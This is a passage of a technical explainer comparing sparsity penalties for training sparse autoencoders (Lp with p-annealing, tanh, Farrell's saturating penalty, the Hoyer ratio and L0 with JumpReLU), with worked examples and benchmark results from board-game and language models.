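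### Why a power and not another function?

*Sparsify* previewed a proposal by Ben Wright and Sharkey to replace L1 with a power below one. They thought this penalty needed fewer active latents for a given reconstruction error, at least in some real models, but warned that results might be mixed. A commenter asked whether anything justified using a power rather than tanh, the sum of $\log(1 + f_i)$, or the product of all the $(1 + f_i)$. The product grows exponentially with the number of active latents, equaling $2^k$ when $k$ latents are active and each has an activation of one. On a single toy example, the product did slightly better than tanh and the square root.

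One toy example proves little, but the one-latent formula implies that reducing shrinkage doesn't require a power. Any penalty whose slope falls as the activation grows will shrink large activations less. For example, $\log(1 + f)$ has slope $1/(1 + f)$, and in the running example it gives an activation of 1.82, practically the same as the 1.81 from the square root. Its slope at zero is one rather than infinite, and with $\lambda = 1$ the one-latent loss has a single minimum, so the latent can't get stuck at zero. It also discourages duplicates, since the penalty is 1.10 for one activation of 2 and 1.39 for two activations of 1. However, it resembles L0 less than the square root does, because a latent switches on smoothly at a true value of 0.5, as under L1.

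*Research Report* compares replacements for L1 on a model trained to play Othello and shows that penalties that all target L0 can give quite different results. It counted the latents that were good at detecting what was on a particular square of the board. The best SAE with a smoothed version of L0 had 38, the L1 baseline had 29, and a penalty that compares a power of the summed activations with the sum of their powers gave 21. The study did not include a plain Lp penalty. Its settings were largely educated guesses, and it treats the results as leads for further study.

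Lp has long been used in compressed sensing, where engineers recover a sparse signal from a small number of measurements, and powers below one often give sparser solutions than L1. This evidence only partly carries over to SAEs, because the dictionary in compressed sensing is usually known in advance, whereas an SAE has to learn it. A more practical argument for Lp is that lowering $p$ moves the penalty continuously from L1 almost to L0, so training can start where optimisation is easy and end close to the real goal.

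### How p-annealing works

Karvonen and colleagues built a training method, p-annealing, on this property. In their board-game study they report that starting with a low power tended to leave training in poor local optima. They adapted an existing technique from compressed sensing that solves the L1 problem first and then gradually lowers the power. The procedure has three parts:

1. For the first 10,000 training steps, $p$ stays at 1, so the SAE trains with ordinary L1.
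2. From then on, $p$ falls linearly and reaches 0.2 at the end of training.
3. Each time $p$ changes, the training code rescales $\lambda$ so that the total penalty stays about the same.

The SAEs trained on 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, or about 36,600 steps. The penalty was therefore L1 for a little over a quarter of training, and afterwards $p$ fell by about 0.00003 per step.

The third part is necessary because lowering $p$ changes the size of the penalty as well as its shape. Karvonen and colleagues found that a constant $\lambda$ was far too weak at the start, when $p$ was high, and gave worse results than a low power throughout. Their method keeps the activations from the last $q$ batches in a queue, computes the penalty on them with the old and the new power, and multiplies $\lambda$ by the ratio:

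$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\,\frac{\sum f^{\,p_s}}{\sum f^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

Here $s$ is the training step, and both sums run over all latents and all inputs in the queue.

For example, suppose the queue contains just three active latents, at 0.1, 1 and 4, and $p$ moves from 1 to 0.9. (In practice a change this large takes about 3,300 steps.) The old sum is 5.1. The new one is $0.126 + 1 + 3.482 = 4.608$, so $\lambda$ is multiplied by $5.1/4.608 \approx 1.11$. The total penalty is the same as before, but its distribution has changed. The next table shows the push on each latent, meaning $\lambda$ times the slope of the penalty, with $\lambda$ starting at 1. The last row continues to $p = 0.2$ on the artificial assumption that the activations never change:

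| Power $p$ | $\lambda$ | Push at 0.1 | Push at 1 | Push at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.73 | 2.18 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

By the end, the push on the weakest latent has more than doubled and the push on the strongest has dropped by almost 90%. The weakest latent probably switches off along the way, while the strongest recovers most of the activation it lost under L1.

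The same change in $p$ can also lower $\lambda$. For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, it multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.89, because a number between zero and one gets larger when the power it is raised to falls. A constant $\lambda$ was too weak at high $p$, which suggests that small activations dominated in the actual SAEs and that $\lambda$ mostly fell during annealing.

The rescaling keeps the total penalty constant only at the moment $p$ changes. L0 can still change as the latents adjust to the new penalty, so researchers who want a particular sparsity have to try a range of starting values for $\lambda$. Karvonen and colleagues used values from 0.02 to 2.

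After training, a p-annealed SAE is an ordinary ReLU SAE and requires the same computation to run, while a gated SAE requires about 50% more per forward pass. The two methods are easy to combine, because p-annealing only replaces the L1 term, and a gated SAE is trained with one. Karvonen and colleagues also trained this combination and found that it needed different values of $\lambda$.

### Tests on chess and Othello

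To compare the methods, Karvonen and colleagues used two small language models trained to continue written records of chess and Othello games. The records contain only moves, but earlier work had shown that both models represent the board internally. Researchers can therefore list the concepts that a good SAE ought to find, which they can't do for ordinary text. The chess list has 768 entries, one for each type of piece on each square, such as a white knight on f3. The Othello list has 128. A second chess list covers strategic properties such as pins, forks and castling rights.

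The team trained over 500 SAEs for each game on 512-dimensional activations from the sixth of eight layers. Each SAE had either 4,096 or 8,192 latents. They scored the SAEs against the lists using two new metrics.

*Coverage* measures how well individual latents match individual properties. It treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector that fires when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and scores the detector by F1, which combines precision and recall. A latent that fires only when a knight is on f3, but misses half of those positions, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Coverage is the best F1 that any latent achieves for each property, averaged over all properties.

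*Board reconstruction* measures how well the latents together reveal the whole position. The first step uses 1,000 games to find every latent that is at least 95% precise for some property. On 1,000 new games, a property is then predicted to hold whenever one of its precise latents is active, and the resulting board is scored by F1. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces does well on this metric but badly on coverage.

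The best scores for the square-by-square properties are below. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained with the correct answers, so its score indicates how much information the activations contain.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
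| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

P-annealing consistently beat a constant L1 penalty, both on coverage and on the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. It achieved coverage comparable to that of gated SAEs with less compute, but gated SAEs recovered more of the loss in the chess comparison.

The board-game results are fairly good evidence for p-annealing over L1, at least for models this small and for concepts that researchers chose in advance. The choice of metric also matters, because SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones scored better on the new metrics.

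Gated SAEs and p-annealing improved $\gamma$, which measures shrinkage, by similar amounts over the L1 baseline. The reported values, about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, are broken down by game but not by training method, so we can't tell how much shrinkage remains after p-annealing. If 0.80 describes the annealed Othello SAEs, their reconstructions were still about a fifth too small, which would be a lot for a penalty that ends at $p = 0.2$.

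A difference in the loss functions also complicates the comparison with gated SAEs. As written in the study, the standard SAE minimises the length of the error and the gated SAE minimises the squared length, which changes the shrinkage formula. With an unsquared error, an active latent falls short by $\lambda$ times the slope of the penalty times the length of the whole remaining error, so an SAE that reconstructs poorly also shrinks more. The comparison between p-annealing and L1 avoids this problem if annealing changes only the penalty term, as the study describes.

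### Tests on language models

The results on ordinary language models are less favourable. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Pythia-160M and Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, at the learning rate used in the board-game study. Three of the researchers had also worked on p-annealing, so careless implementation probably does not explain p-annealing's results.

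With fewer than 100 active latents, p-annealing ranked sixth of the seven methods on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, ahead of only the standard ReLU SAE. Gated SAEs ranked fourth. Between 100 and 500 active latents, most methods were about equally good, but p-annealing and the standard SAE still did worse.

Only these two use a plain ReLU encoder with no other mechanism for selecting active latents. The other five use TopK or one of its variants, a learned threshold or a separate gate. This pattern is what one would expect if the encoder, and not only the slope of the penalty, limits the reconstruction, but it isn't proof because the methods differ in other ways too. An Lp penalty on a JumpReLU encoder would be a more direct test.

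P-annealing did better on feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays off on some inputs because a more specific latent is active instead. For example, a latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. P-annealed SAEs consistently had less absorption than gated ones, and every alternative in *SAEBench* had less than the standard SAE.

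The second result is surprising, because lower powers should increase the incentive for absorption. Suppose two concepts occur together, each with size 1 and in directions at right angles. With a separate latent for each concept, the total penalty is 2 under both L1 and the square root. A single latent for the combination needs an activation of 1.41, which reduces the penalty by 29% to 1.41 under L1 and by 41% to 1.19 under the square root. Something else in training must outweigh this incentive, but the benchmark does not show what it is.

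There is also some evidence that p-annealed latents are comparatively easy to interpret. *CE-Bench* (2025) scored 36 SAEs of six types on the same Gemma model, each with 65,000 latents, and p-annealing and TopK consistently got the highest scores. But the score is a prediction of interpretability from other measurements, and it varies with sparsity. SAEs trained with a penalty only approximately reach their target L0, so differences in sparsity could account for part of one type's advantage over another.

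Researchers still include p-annealing in evaluations, such as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the SAEs from *SAEBench*, but they less often try to improve it. *Aligned Training* combined p-annealing with a constraint that fixes the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder vector at one. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and three random starting points, the combination explained more of the variance in the activations than p-annealing alone at most sparsity levels. P-annealing alone scored marginally higher on loss recovered, but only for the sparsest SAEs, and it left roughly 27% of its latents dead.

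## Penalties that level off: tanh and similar functions

An Lp penalty goes on rising as an activation grows, so it never quite stops pulling strong latents down, and its infinite slope at zero can trap a useful latent there. The tanh penalty reduces both problems. It charges each activation

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

where $\tanh$, the hyperbolic tangent, starts at zero with a slope of one and levels off at a height of one. $A$ and $B$ are positive constants, and $A$ takes the place of $\lambda$. The slope of the penalty is

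$$A\left(1-\tanh^2(Bf)\right)$$

At zero the slope equals $A$, so the penalty pushes a latent on the edge of activating toward zero as strongly as L1 does with $\lambda = A$. By $Bf = 3$ the slope has dropped to 1% of $A$. With $B = 1$, the penalty is therefore almost the same for an activation of 3 as for one of 300.

In the running example, with $A = B = 1$ and a true value of 2, the shrinkage formula becomes

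$$f = 2 - \frac{1 - \tanh^2(f)}{2}$$

which settles at 1.96. The latent loses only 0.04, less than under L1 or the square root:

| True value $x$ | L1 | $p = 0.5$ | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 9.50 | 9.92 | 10.00 |

Near zero, where latents switch on or off, tanh behaves almost exactly like L1. It also discourages duplicate latents, because the penalty is 1.52 for two activations of 1 but 0.96 for a single activation of 2.

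Unlike an Lp penalty, tanh levels off around a particular activation size, roughly $1/B$. If $B$ goes to zero while $A$ stays fixed, the penalty becomes L1. If $B$ grows while the ceiling $A/B$ stays fixed, it approaches L0 multiplied by that ceiling. As the penalty gets closer to L0, a second local minimum can again appear at zero, once $AB$ exceeds about 2.6. But the slope at zero is finite, so a weakly active latent can still grow if its true value is above $A/2$.

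### Better reconstructions, worse latents

Adam Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried the tanh penalty in February 2024. They believed shrinkage was partly why their SAEs recovered less of the language model's loss than they had hoped. On the usual measures, L0 and loss recovered, tanh gave a better tradeoff than L1, often by a wide margin.

Unfortunately, the latents were much harder to interpret. The team eventually traced this to dense latents. The tanh SAEs had many more of them than the L1 SAEs, and the densest ones were active on a considerably larger share of inputs, over 10%. Varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range didn't fix the problem, and neither did several small changes to the architecture. (A small enough $B$ turns the penalty back into L1, so some setting must remove the extra dense latents, but presumably only by giving up the better frontier.)

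The team had no solid explanation, but tentatively suggested that L1 works partly because it penalises latents where they activate strongly, which tanh stops doing. For example, if a latent is active on 20% of tokens with an activation of 5, and $\lambda = 1$, its average penalty per token is 1 under L1 but only 0.2 under tanh with $A = B = 1$. Delisle and Tan later found that an L1 term made influential latents more consistent between training runs, which also suggests that penalising large activations is useful, although their finding concerns consistency, not density.

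The simplest version of the idea is that dense latents survive because the total push towards lower activations is too weak. The team doubted this because a strong enough tanh penalty should then have eliminated them, and it did not. This is reasonable evidence, but the shape of tanh weakens it. At an activation of 5 with $B = 1$, the slope is only $0.0002A$, so raising $A$ from 1 to 100 still gives a push of 0.02. At an activation of 0.5, the slope is $0.79A$, so a latent there would switch off long before one at 5. If the dense latents had large activations, turning up the penalty would mostly have removed other latents.

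The team put tanh aside, though it still thought a solution to shrinkage might well involve a modified penalty. It was more excited about Wright and Sharkey's proposal to fine-tune some of an SAE's parameters after training, with no sparsity penalty.

### The January 2025 recipe

Less than a year later, tanh was back. Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published a training recipe that combines it with decoder-norm weighting, a JumpReLU encoder and a new term for inactive latents. For an SAE, the loss is

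$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - h_i)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the latent's learned threshold and $h_i$ is its pre-activation, the encoder's output before JumpReLU. The constant $c$ corresponds to $B$, and $\lambda_S$ is the ceiling $A/B$.

The suggested values are $c = 4$ and $\lambda_S = 20$, which make this penalty much closer to L0 than the one in the running example. With one latent and a decoder vector of length one, activating the latent lowers the loss only when the true value exceeds about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. At that size, $\tanh(4 \times 4.5)$ differs from one only in the sixteenth decimal place, so any latent worth activating incurs a flat penalty of 20 and practically no shrinkage. The best activation jumps from zero to about 4.5 at this threshold, and the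 JumpReLU encoder can reproduce that jump.

The drawback is a large trap near zero. The slope there is $c\lambda_S = 80$, so the full penalty pushes a very weak activation back to zero unless its true value is above 40. (For scale, with the data rescaled as in April 2024, an average activation vector with 1,000 entries has a length of about 32.) The recipe may avoid much of this trap by raising $\lambda_S$ linearly from zero throughout training. When $\lambda_S$ reaches 1, the trap affects only true values below 2, and strong latents have time to reach the flat part of the penalty before the slope near zero becomes steep. P-annealing applies the same idea in a different way.

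The last term is the pre-activation loss, which is meant to prevent dead latents. It is zero when a latent is active, and otherwise proportional to the distance between the latent's pre-activation and its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, the pre-activation is $-2$ and the decoder norm is 1. The distance is 3, and the term pushes the pre-activation up with a constant gradient of size $\lambda_P$ until the latent activates. The reconstruction error can then start to train the latent to represent something useful. With an ordinary ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, an inactive latent gets no gradient.

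This force has to be tiny because it applies on every input where the latent is off. A latent for a concept that appears in one token out of 10,000 receives it on the other 9,999. The team sets $\lambda_P$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and found the term extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. (Its published formula has the final activation in place of $h_i$, but that is always zero for an inactive latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which uses the same recipe, gives the formula with the pre-activation, as the name of the term implies.)

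The team also chooses each latent's starting offset so that about 10,000 latents are active on every input at the beginning. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, each one then starts out active on 7.6% of inputs. The team thinks this matters for avoiding dead latents too. Compared with Anthropic's recipe of April 2024, much had changed at once:

| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | L1, weighted by decoder norm | tanh, weighted by decoder norm |
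| Encoder | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Coefficient reaches its final value | early in training | at the end of training |
| Term for inactive latents | none | pre-activation loss |
| Default learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |

The team acknowledged that it had not extensively tested these decisions by removing or changing each one separately. We therefore don't know which change made tanh attractive again, or whether the dense latents of 2024 had gone away. They may have remained, because the penalty is nearly L0 with these settings, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found more dense latents in JumpReLU SAEs with a direct L0 penalty than in gated SAEs.

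### Outside users and later releases

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the recipe came without benchmarks or sample code and that most researchers ignored it at first. The post describes struggling with Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU recipe, in which L0 hardly responded to the sparsity coefficient until training had passed about a billion tokens. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded normally and training needed far fewer tokens.

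It also worked on toy data with a known number of active concepts per input, where the author had never got the original recipe to work. L0 tended to settle at the true number over a range of coefficients, though L1 SAEs do this more consistently. On the language model Gemma 2, the author compared the recipe with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch instead of on each input. Small groups of latents from Anthropic-style SAEs were better at classifying text when L0 was high.

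These results are encouraging for the recipe, but we can't tell from them how much tanh contributed, because DeepMind's version differs in more than its sparsity penalty. It also has no pre-activation loss, and it uses its straight-through estimator to train only the thresholds, whereas Anthropic passes the estimator's substitute gradient to all the parameters.

Anthropic kept tanh in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), training cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of a language model from that part's input instead of reconstructing the input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. JumpReLU combined with tanh gave a modestly better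 tradeoff between squared error and L0 than the alternatives the researchers tried. They suspected that other choices could do about as well, so this is much weaker support for tanh than the wide margin reported in February 2024.

A later Anthropic post, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, specifies the penalty only as "e.g. L1 or tanh". It covers sparse mixtures of linear transforms, which replace each latent's decoder vector with a small matrix. Outside Anthropic, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026) still used tanh to train cross-layer transcoders on image models. It combined tanh with a simpler pre-activation loss that pushes up every latent's pre-activation whether or not the latent is active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) compares four kinds of cross-layer transcoder, none of which uses tanh. Three use variants of TopK, and the fourth uses a direct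 L0 penalty.

In cross-layer transcoders, flat penalties also have the weakness that they may barely increase when a latent uses more decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues concatenate a latent's decoder vectors and weight its activation by the length of the result. If a latent with one decoder vector of length one gains three more of the same length, the concatenated length only doubles, and an L1 penalty would double too. With $c = 4$ and an activation of 1, the tanh penalty rises only from 0.9993 to 1.0000.

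*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, argues that extra decoder vectors that add little to the sparsity penalty encourage the transcoder to skip steps in the language model's computation. The post's example is a two-layer network built to compute whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The second layer has to combine results from the first, but the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer showed no such imbalance.

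The joined length would create some of this incentive under L1 too, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of tanh. One remedy is to measure the length of each decoder vector separately and add the lengths up. A commenter who tried this on the language model Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active latents were spread across layers. The change also widened the range of decoder norms, which made $c$ harder to set, because a penalty with a built-in activation size works well only if that size suits most latents.

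### Farrell's penalty and its frequency floor

Tanh is only one of many functions that level off. Farrell, in *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, replaced L1 with

$$\lambda_0\sum_i \frac{f_i}{f_i + \varepsilon}$$

Each term is zero for an inactive latent, one half at $f = \varepsilon$, and close to one for large activations. Its slope is $\varepsilon/(f+\varepsilon)^2$. With Farrell's choice of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a coefficient of 1, the running example gives 1.98, slightly better than tanh. But the slope at zero is 5, so a latent with a true value of 2 gets stuck at zero if its activation starts below about 0.025.

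A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the function closer to L0 but weakens its gradient at larger activations. In training, lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 improved the squared error very slightly, but the SAE needed more tokens to reach that error.

Farrell also added a second term to keep latents alive. Let $s_i$ be the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, and let $s_{\min}$ be the lowest acceptable share, here one in 100,000. The loss includes

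$$\lambda_{\min}\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\log_{10}s_{\min} - \log_{10}s_i\big)$$

This frequency floor adds no penalty for a latent above the minimum. A latent active on one token in a million is a factor of ten below the minimum and gets a penalty of $\lambda_{\min}$, and one active on one token in ten million gets twice that. A batch of 4,096 tokens is far too small to measure such low frequencies, so Farrell averaged each latent's frequency over many training steps and computed the gradient from the current batch alone. To make that gradient possible, Farrell approximated the frequency as the average of $f/(f+\varepsilon)$ over tokens.

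The experiment used the residual stream of GPT-2 small, just before layer 1. Farrell trained five SAEs with different values of $\lambda_0$ for about 300 million tokens each, and compared them with an existing L1 SAE by Joseph Bloom:

| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| $\lambda_0 = 3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| $\lambda_0 = 3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16.94 | 0.00074 | 86 |
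| $\lambda_0 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| $\lambda_0 = 7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10.95 | 0.00087 | 161 |
| $\lambda_0 = 9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

The SAE with $\lambda_0 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ had 6% lower L0 and about 30% lower error than the reference. The sparsest SAE used 37% fewer active latents and still had 15% lower error. Farrell saw similar improvements at layers 2 and 9.

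Much of this gain came from the floor. When Farrell removed it and kept the new penalty, half or more of the latents died and the error was a few times higher, much as with L1 alone. With the floor in place, an ordinary L1 penalty gave a similar error to the new penalty but about twice the L0. This suggests that the floor was responsible for most of the reduction in error, and the new penalty for the lower L0. However, these were quick experiments by one researcher, without repeated runs.

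Dense latents appeared here too. The SAE with $\lambda_0 = 7 \times 10^{-5}$ had seven latents active on more than 20% of tokens, and the L1 reference had none. Several tracked a token's position in the text, one responded to short prepositions, and another to the tokens after a line break. The same or very similar latents appeared in all five SAEs, so tripling the penalty did not remove them. This matches Anthropic's experience with tanh. Farrell found them reasonably interpretable and wasn't sure they were a problem.

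However, Farrell also tried tanh and saw no dense latents, although L0 and squared error were worse than with $f/(f+\varepsilon)$. The absence of dense latents conflicts with Anthropic's result from February 2024. The two experiments used different models, and Farrell's tanh trial was brief, so we can conclude only that a penalty that levels off does not always produce dense latents.

### The Othello comparison

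*Research Report*, the Othello study, smooths L0 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from nearly zero to nearly one over a chosen range of activations. Unlike tanh, which is steepest at zero, the sigmoid is steepest in the middle of that range, so it pushes hardest on moderate activations.

A latent counted as a good classifier if it could tell, with an AUROC above 0.9, whether a particular square was empty, held one of the player's own pieces or held an opponent's piece. AUROC is the probability that the latent is more active on a random position where the property holds than on one where it does not. The best SAE of each kind scored as follows:

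| Method | Good classifiers |
|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | 1 |
| L1 | 29 |
| Penalty on activations outside the top $k$ | 28 |
| Smoothed step | 38 |
| Ordinary TopK | 34 |
| TopK with a variable $k$ | 43 |
| Leaky TopK | 45 |

Leaky TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations unchanged and shrinks the rest to a small value instead of setting them to zero. This probably helps because latents outside the top $k$ still receive a gradient. None of the leaky SAEs had dead latents, while the best ordinary TopK SAE had 15.1%.

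The smoothed step's lead over L1 is less impressive than it looks. An earlier L1 SAE trained in nearly the same way found 33 good classifiers instead of 29, so the smoothed step's lead of nine is only about twice the difference between two L1 runs. The author also searched over many settings for each new method and reported the best SAE, but trained the L1 baseline once, with a coefficient from an earlier search. The SAEs also differed in sparsity. The best smoothed-step SAE was not very sparse, with about a third of its latents having an activation above 1 on an average input. Leaky TopK has a larger lead, but it has no sparsity penalty, so a flatter penalty can't explain its lead.

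### Penalties that ignore scale

All the penalties so far fall to zero when the activations do. A different approach is to measure only how concentrated the activations are, whatever their overall size. The best-known measure of this kind is the Hoyer ratio, which divides the sum of the activations by their length as a vector:

$$H(\mathbf{f}) = \frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i f_i^2}}$$

For $k$ equal activations, the ratio is $\sqrt{k}$, so one active latent gives 1 and four equal ones give 2. The square of the ratio therefore acts as a soft count of active latents. Multiplying all the activations by the same number does not change the ratio. It was used for tasks such as sharpening blurred images long before SAEs. *DeepHoyer* (2019), which applies the ratio to the weights of neural networks, cites a survey in which the ratio met five of six desirable criteria for a sparsity measure, more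 than any other common measure.

In the running example, the ratio equals one for any positive activation, so its slope is zero and the latent reconstructs 2 exactly. With several latents, the penalty does distort their sizes, but in a new way. Its slope with respect to one activation is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial f_i} = \frac{1}{\|\mathbf{f}\|}\left(1 - \frac{f_i\sum_j f_j}{\|\mathbf{f}\|^2}\right)$$

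For activations of 4 and 1, this gives $-0.04$ and $+0.17$, so gradient descent raises the larger activation and lowers the smaller one. The two effects balance, and the vector as a whole neither grows nor shrinks. $\gamma$ could therefore be close to one even when strong latents are too large and weak ones too small.

The ratio can also compare the activations of a single latent across many inputs. It then rewards the latent for being active rarely, and rescaling the latent no longer changes the penalty, which closes the decoder-norm loophole without a constraint or a weight. (When the ratio compares latents on one input, the loophole stays open, because shrinking one activation and lengthening its decoder vector does change the ratio.)

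Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, compute the ratio for each latent across inputs. Each latent multiplies two linear functions of the input, so unlike an ordinary SAE latent, it can detect curved structures as well as single directions, and its activation can be negative. They rescale the ratio to run from 0, when a latent is active on only one input, to 1, when it is equally active on all of them. They argue that L1 and similar penalties reward making every activation small, which can leave latents dead, whereas a scale-free penalty rewards activity that stands out from the latent's usual level.

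Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, kept the penalty and added a learned offset for each latent, so that the latent's usual level need not be zero. They gradually raised the penalty coefficient to 0.3 over the first 256 of 2,048 training steps. About 10% of the latents in their published autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 were dense, even though the penalty targets density directly. They compared the reconstructions with those of an ordinary TopK SAE, but the latents are so different that we can learn little about the penalty from the comparison.

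Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) ran a better test in *Beyond the Hard Budget*. They added the Hoyer ratio, computed across latents on each input before the TopK step, to the loss of otherwise ordinary TopK SAEs. The SAEs had 8,192 latents and were trained on three image models and two datasets, with $k$ at 32, 64 or 128. Reconstruction improved slightly in all 18 combinations. In 16 of them, the images that most strongly activated a latent also became more similar to one another on average. They used this similarity as a measure of interpretability, and chose the penalty's coefficient to maximise it on separate validation data.

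The number of dead latents never fell and in most cases rose, at worst from 140 to 254, or 3% of all latents. Scale invariance alone therefore doesn't protect latents from dying. The likely reason is that, as the slope above shows, the ratio pushes down the smaller activations on each input, so a latent that is rarely among the strongest gets pushed down most of the time. The version computed across inputs may be safer because it compares each latent only with itself.

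Jacquier and colleagues also tried applying an L1 penalty only to the latents that TopK did not select for a given input, so that it does not directly shrink any activation the reconstruction uses. This penalty raised the interpretability measure in all 18 combinations, always by more than the Hoyer ratio did, with little or no loss of reconstruction quality. It also usually reduced the number of dead latents, in one case from 69 to 9.

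## Penalising the number of active latents directly

Tanh and similar penalties level off, so large activations are all penalised about equally. The L0 penalty is the limiting case, adding $\lambda$ for every active latent, whether its activation is 0.1 or 10. The slope of the L0 penalty is zero at every positive activation, so the shrinkage formula gives $f = x$, and in the running example the latent stays at 2.00.

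The penalty still determines whether the latent should be active. The loss is $\lambda = 1$ if the latent is on and reconstructs the input exactly, and $x^2 = 4$ if it is off, so the latent should be on. The two losses are equal at $x = \sqrt{\lambda}$, and below that value the loss is lower with the latent off. An L1 penalty needs $\lambda = 2$ to switch the latent on at the same point, and it then shrinks a true value of 2 to 1.

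*AbsTopK* (2025) derives the best activation function for each penalty when latents don't interact. This is a ReLU with a lowered offset for L1, and JumpReLU with a threshold of $\sqrt{\lambda}$ (in the scaling used here) for L0. A JumpReLU encoder can therefore exactly produce the best activations under an L0 penalty, including the jump that a ReLU can't reproduce.

L0 increases the incentive to merge concepts. If two concepts occur together, separate latents for them incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, while one latent for the combination incurs $\lambda$. Merging them reduces the penalty by 50%, compared with 29% under L1 and 41% under a square-root penalty in the same example.

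### Why ordinary gradients fail

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in *Jumping Ahead*, train JumpReLU SAEs on the L0 penalty itself. As before, $h_i$ is a latent's pre-activation and $\theta_i$ is its threshold. $H$ is the step function, which is one for positive numbers and zero for negative ones. The activation is $f_i = h_i\,H(h_i - \theta_i)$, and the loss is

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i H(h_i-\theta_i)$$

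The threshold appears only inside step functions, so its gradient vanishes for the same reason L0's does, and gradient descent would leave it at its initial value. For example, raising a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing on almost every input.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) concludes from this kind of difficulty that SAEs need a smooth approximation to L0 in practice. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead keep the exact L0 in the loss and approximate only its gradient.

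### How JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds

Their solution starts from the fact that training aims to reduce the average loss over all inputs, and this average does change smoothly with the threshold. Across a million inputs, some pre-activations will lie between 0.50 and 0.51. Raising the threshold past them switches the latent off on those inputs, which saves $\lambda$ each time but makes the reconstruction worse. The gradient of the average loss compares the two effects:

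$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \,\big|\, h_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, that is, how often they fall very close to it. The average of $I_i$ is the extra reconstruction error from switching the latent off on those inputs. (At exactly $h_i = \theta_i$, the formula treats the latent as half on.)

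In the one-latent example, switching off a latent with activation $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to the error, so the gradient is $(\theta^2 - \lambda)\,p(\theta)$. This is negative when the threshold is below $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and positive when it is above, so gradient descent raises low thresholds and lowers high ones until they settle at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, the break-even value from before.

Training code can't compute this gradient exactly, because it sees only one batch of inputs at a time and almost none of them have a pre-activation exactly at the threshold. It estimates the gradient from the inputs whose pre-activations fall within a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold:

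$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\text{inputs in window}}\big(I_i-\lambda\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs in the batch. This is a form of kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a density from a finite sample.

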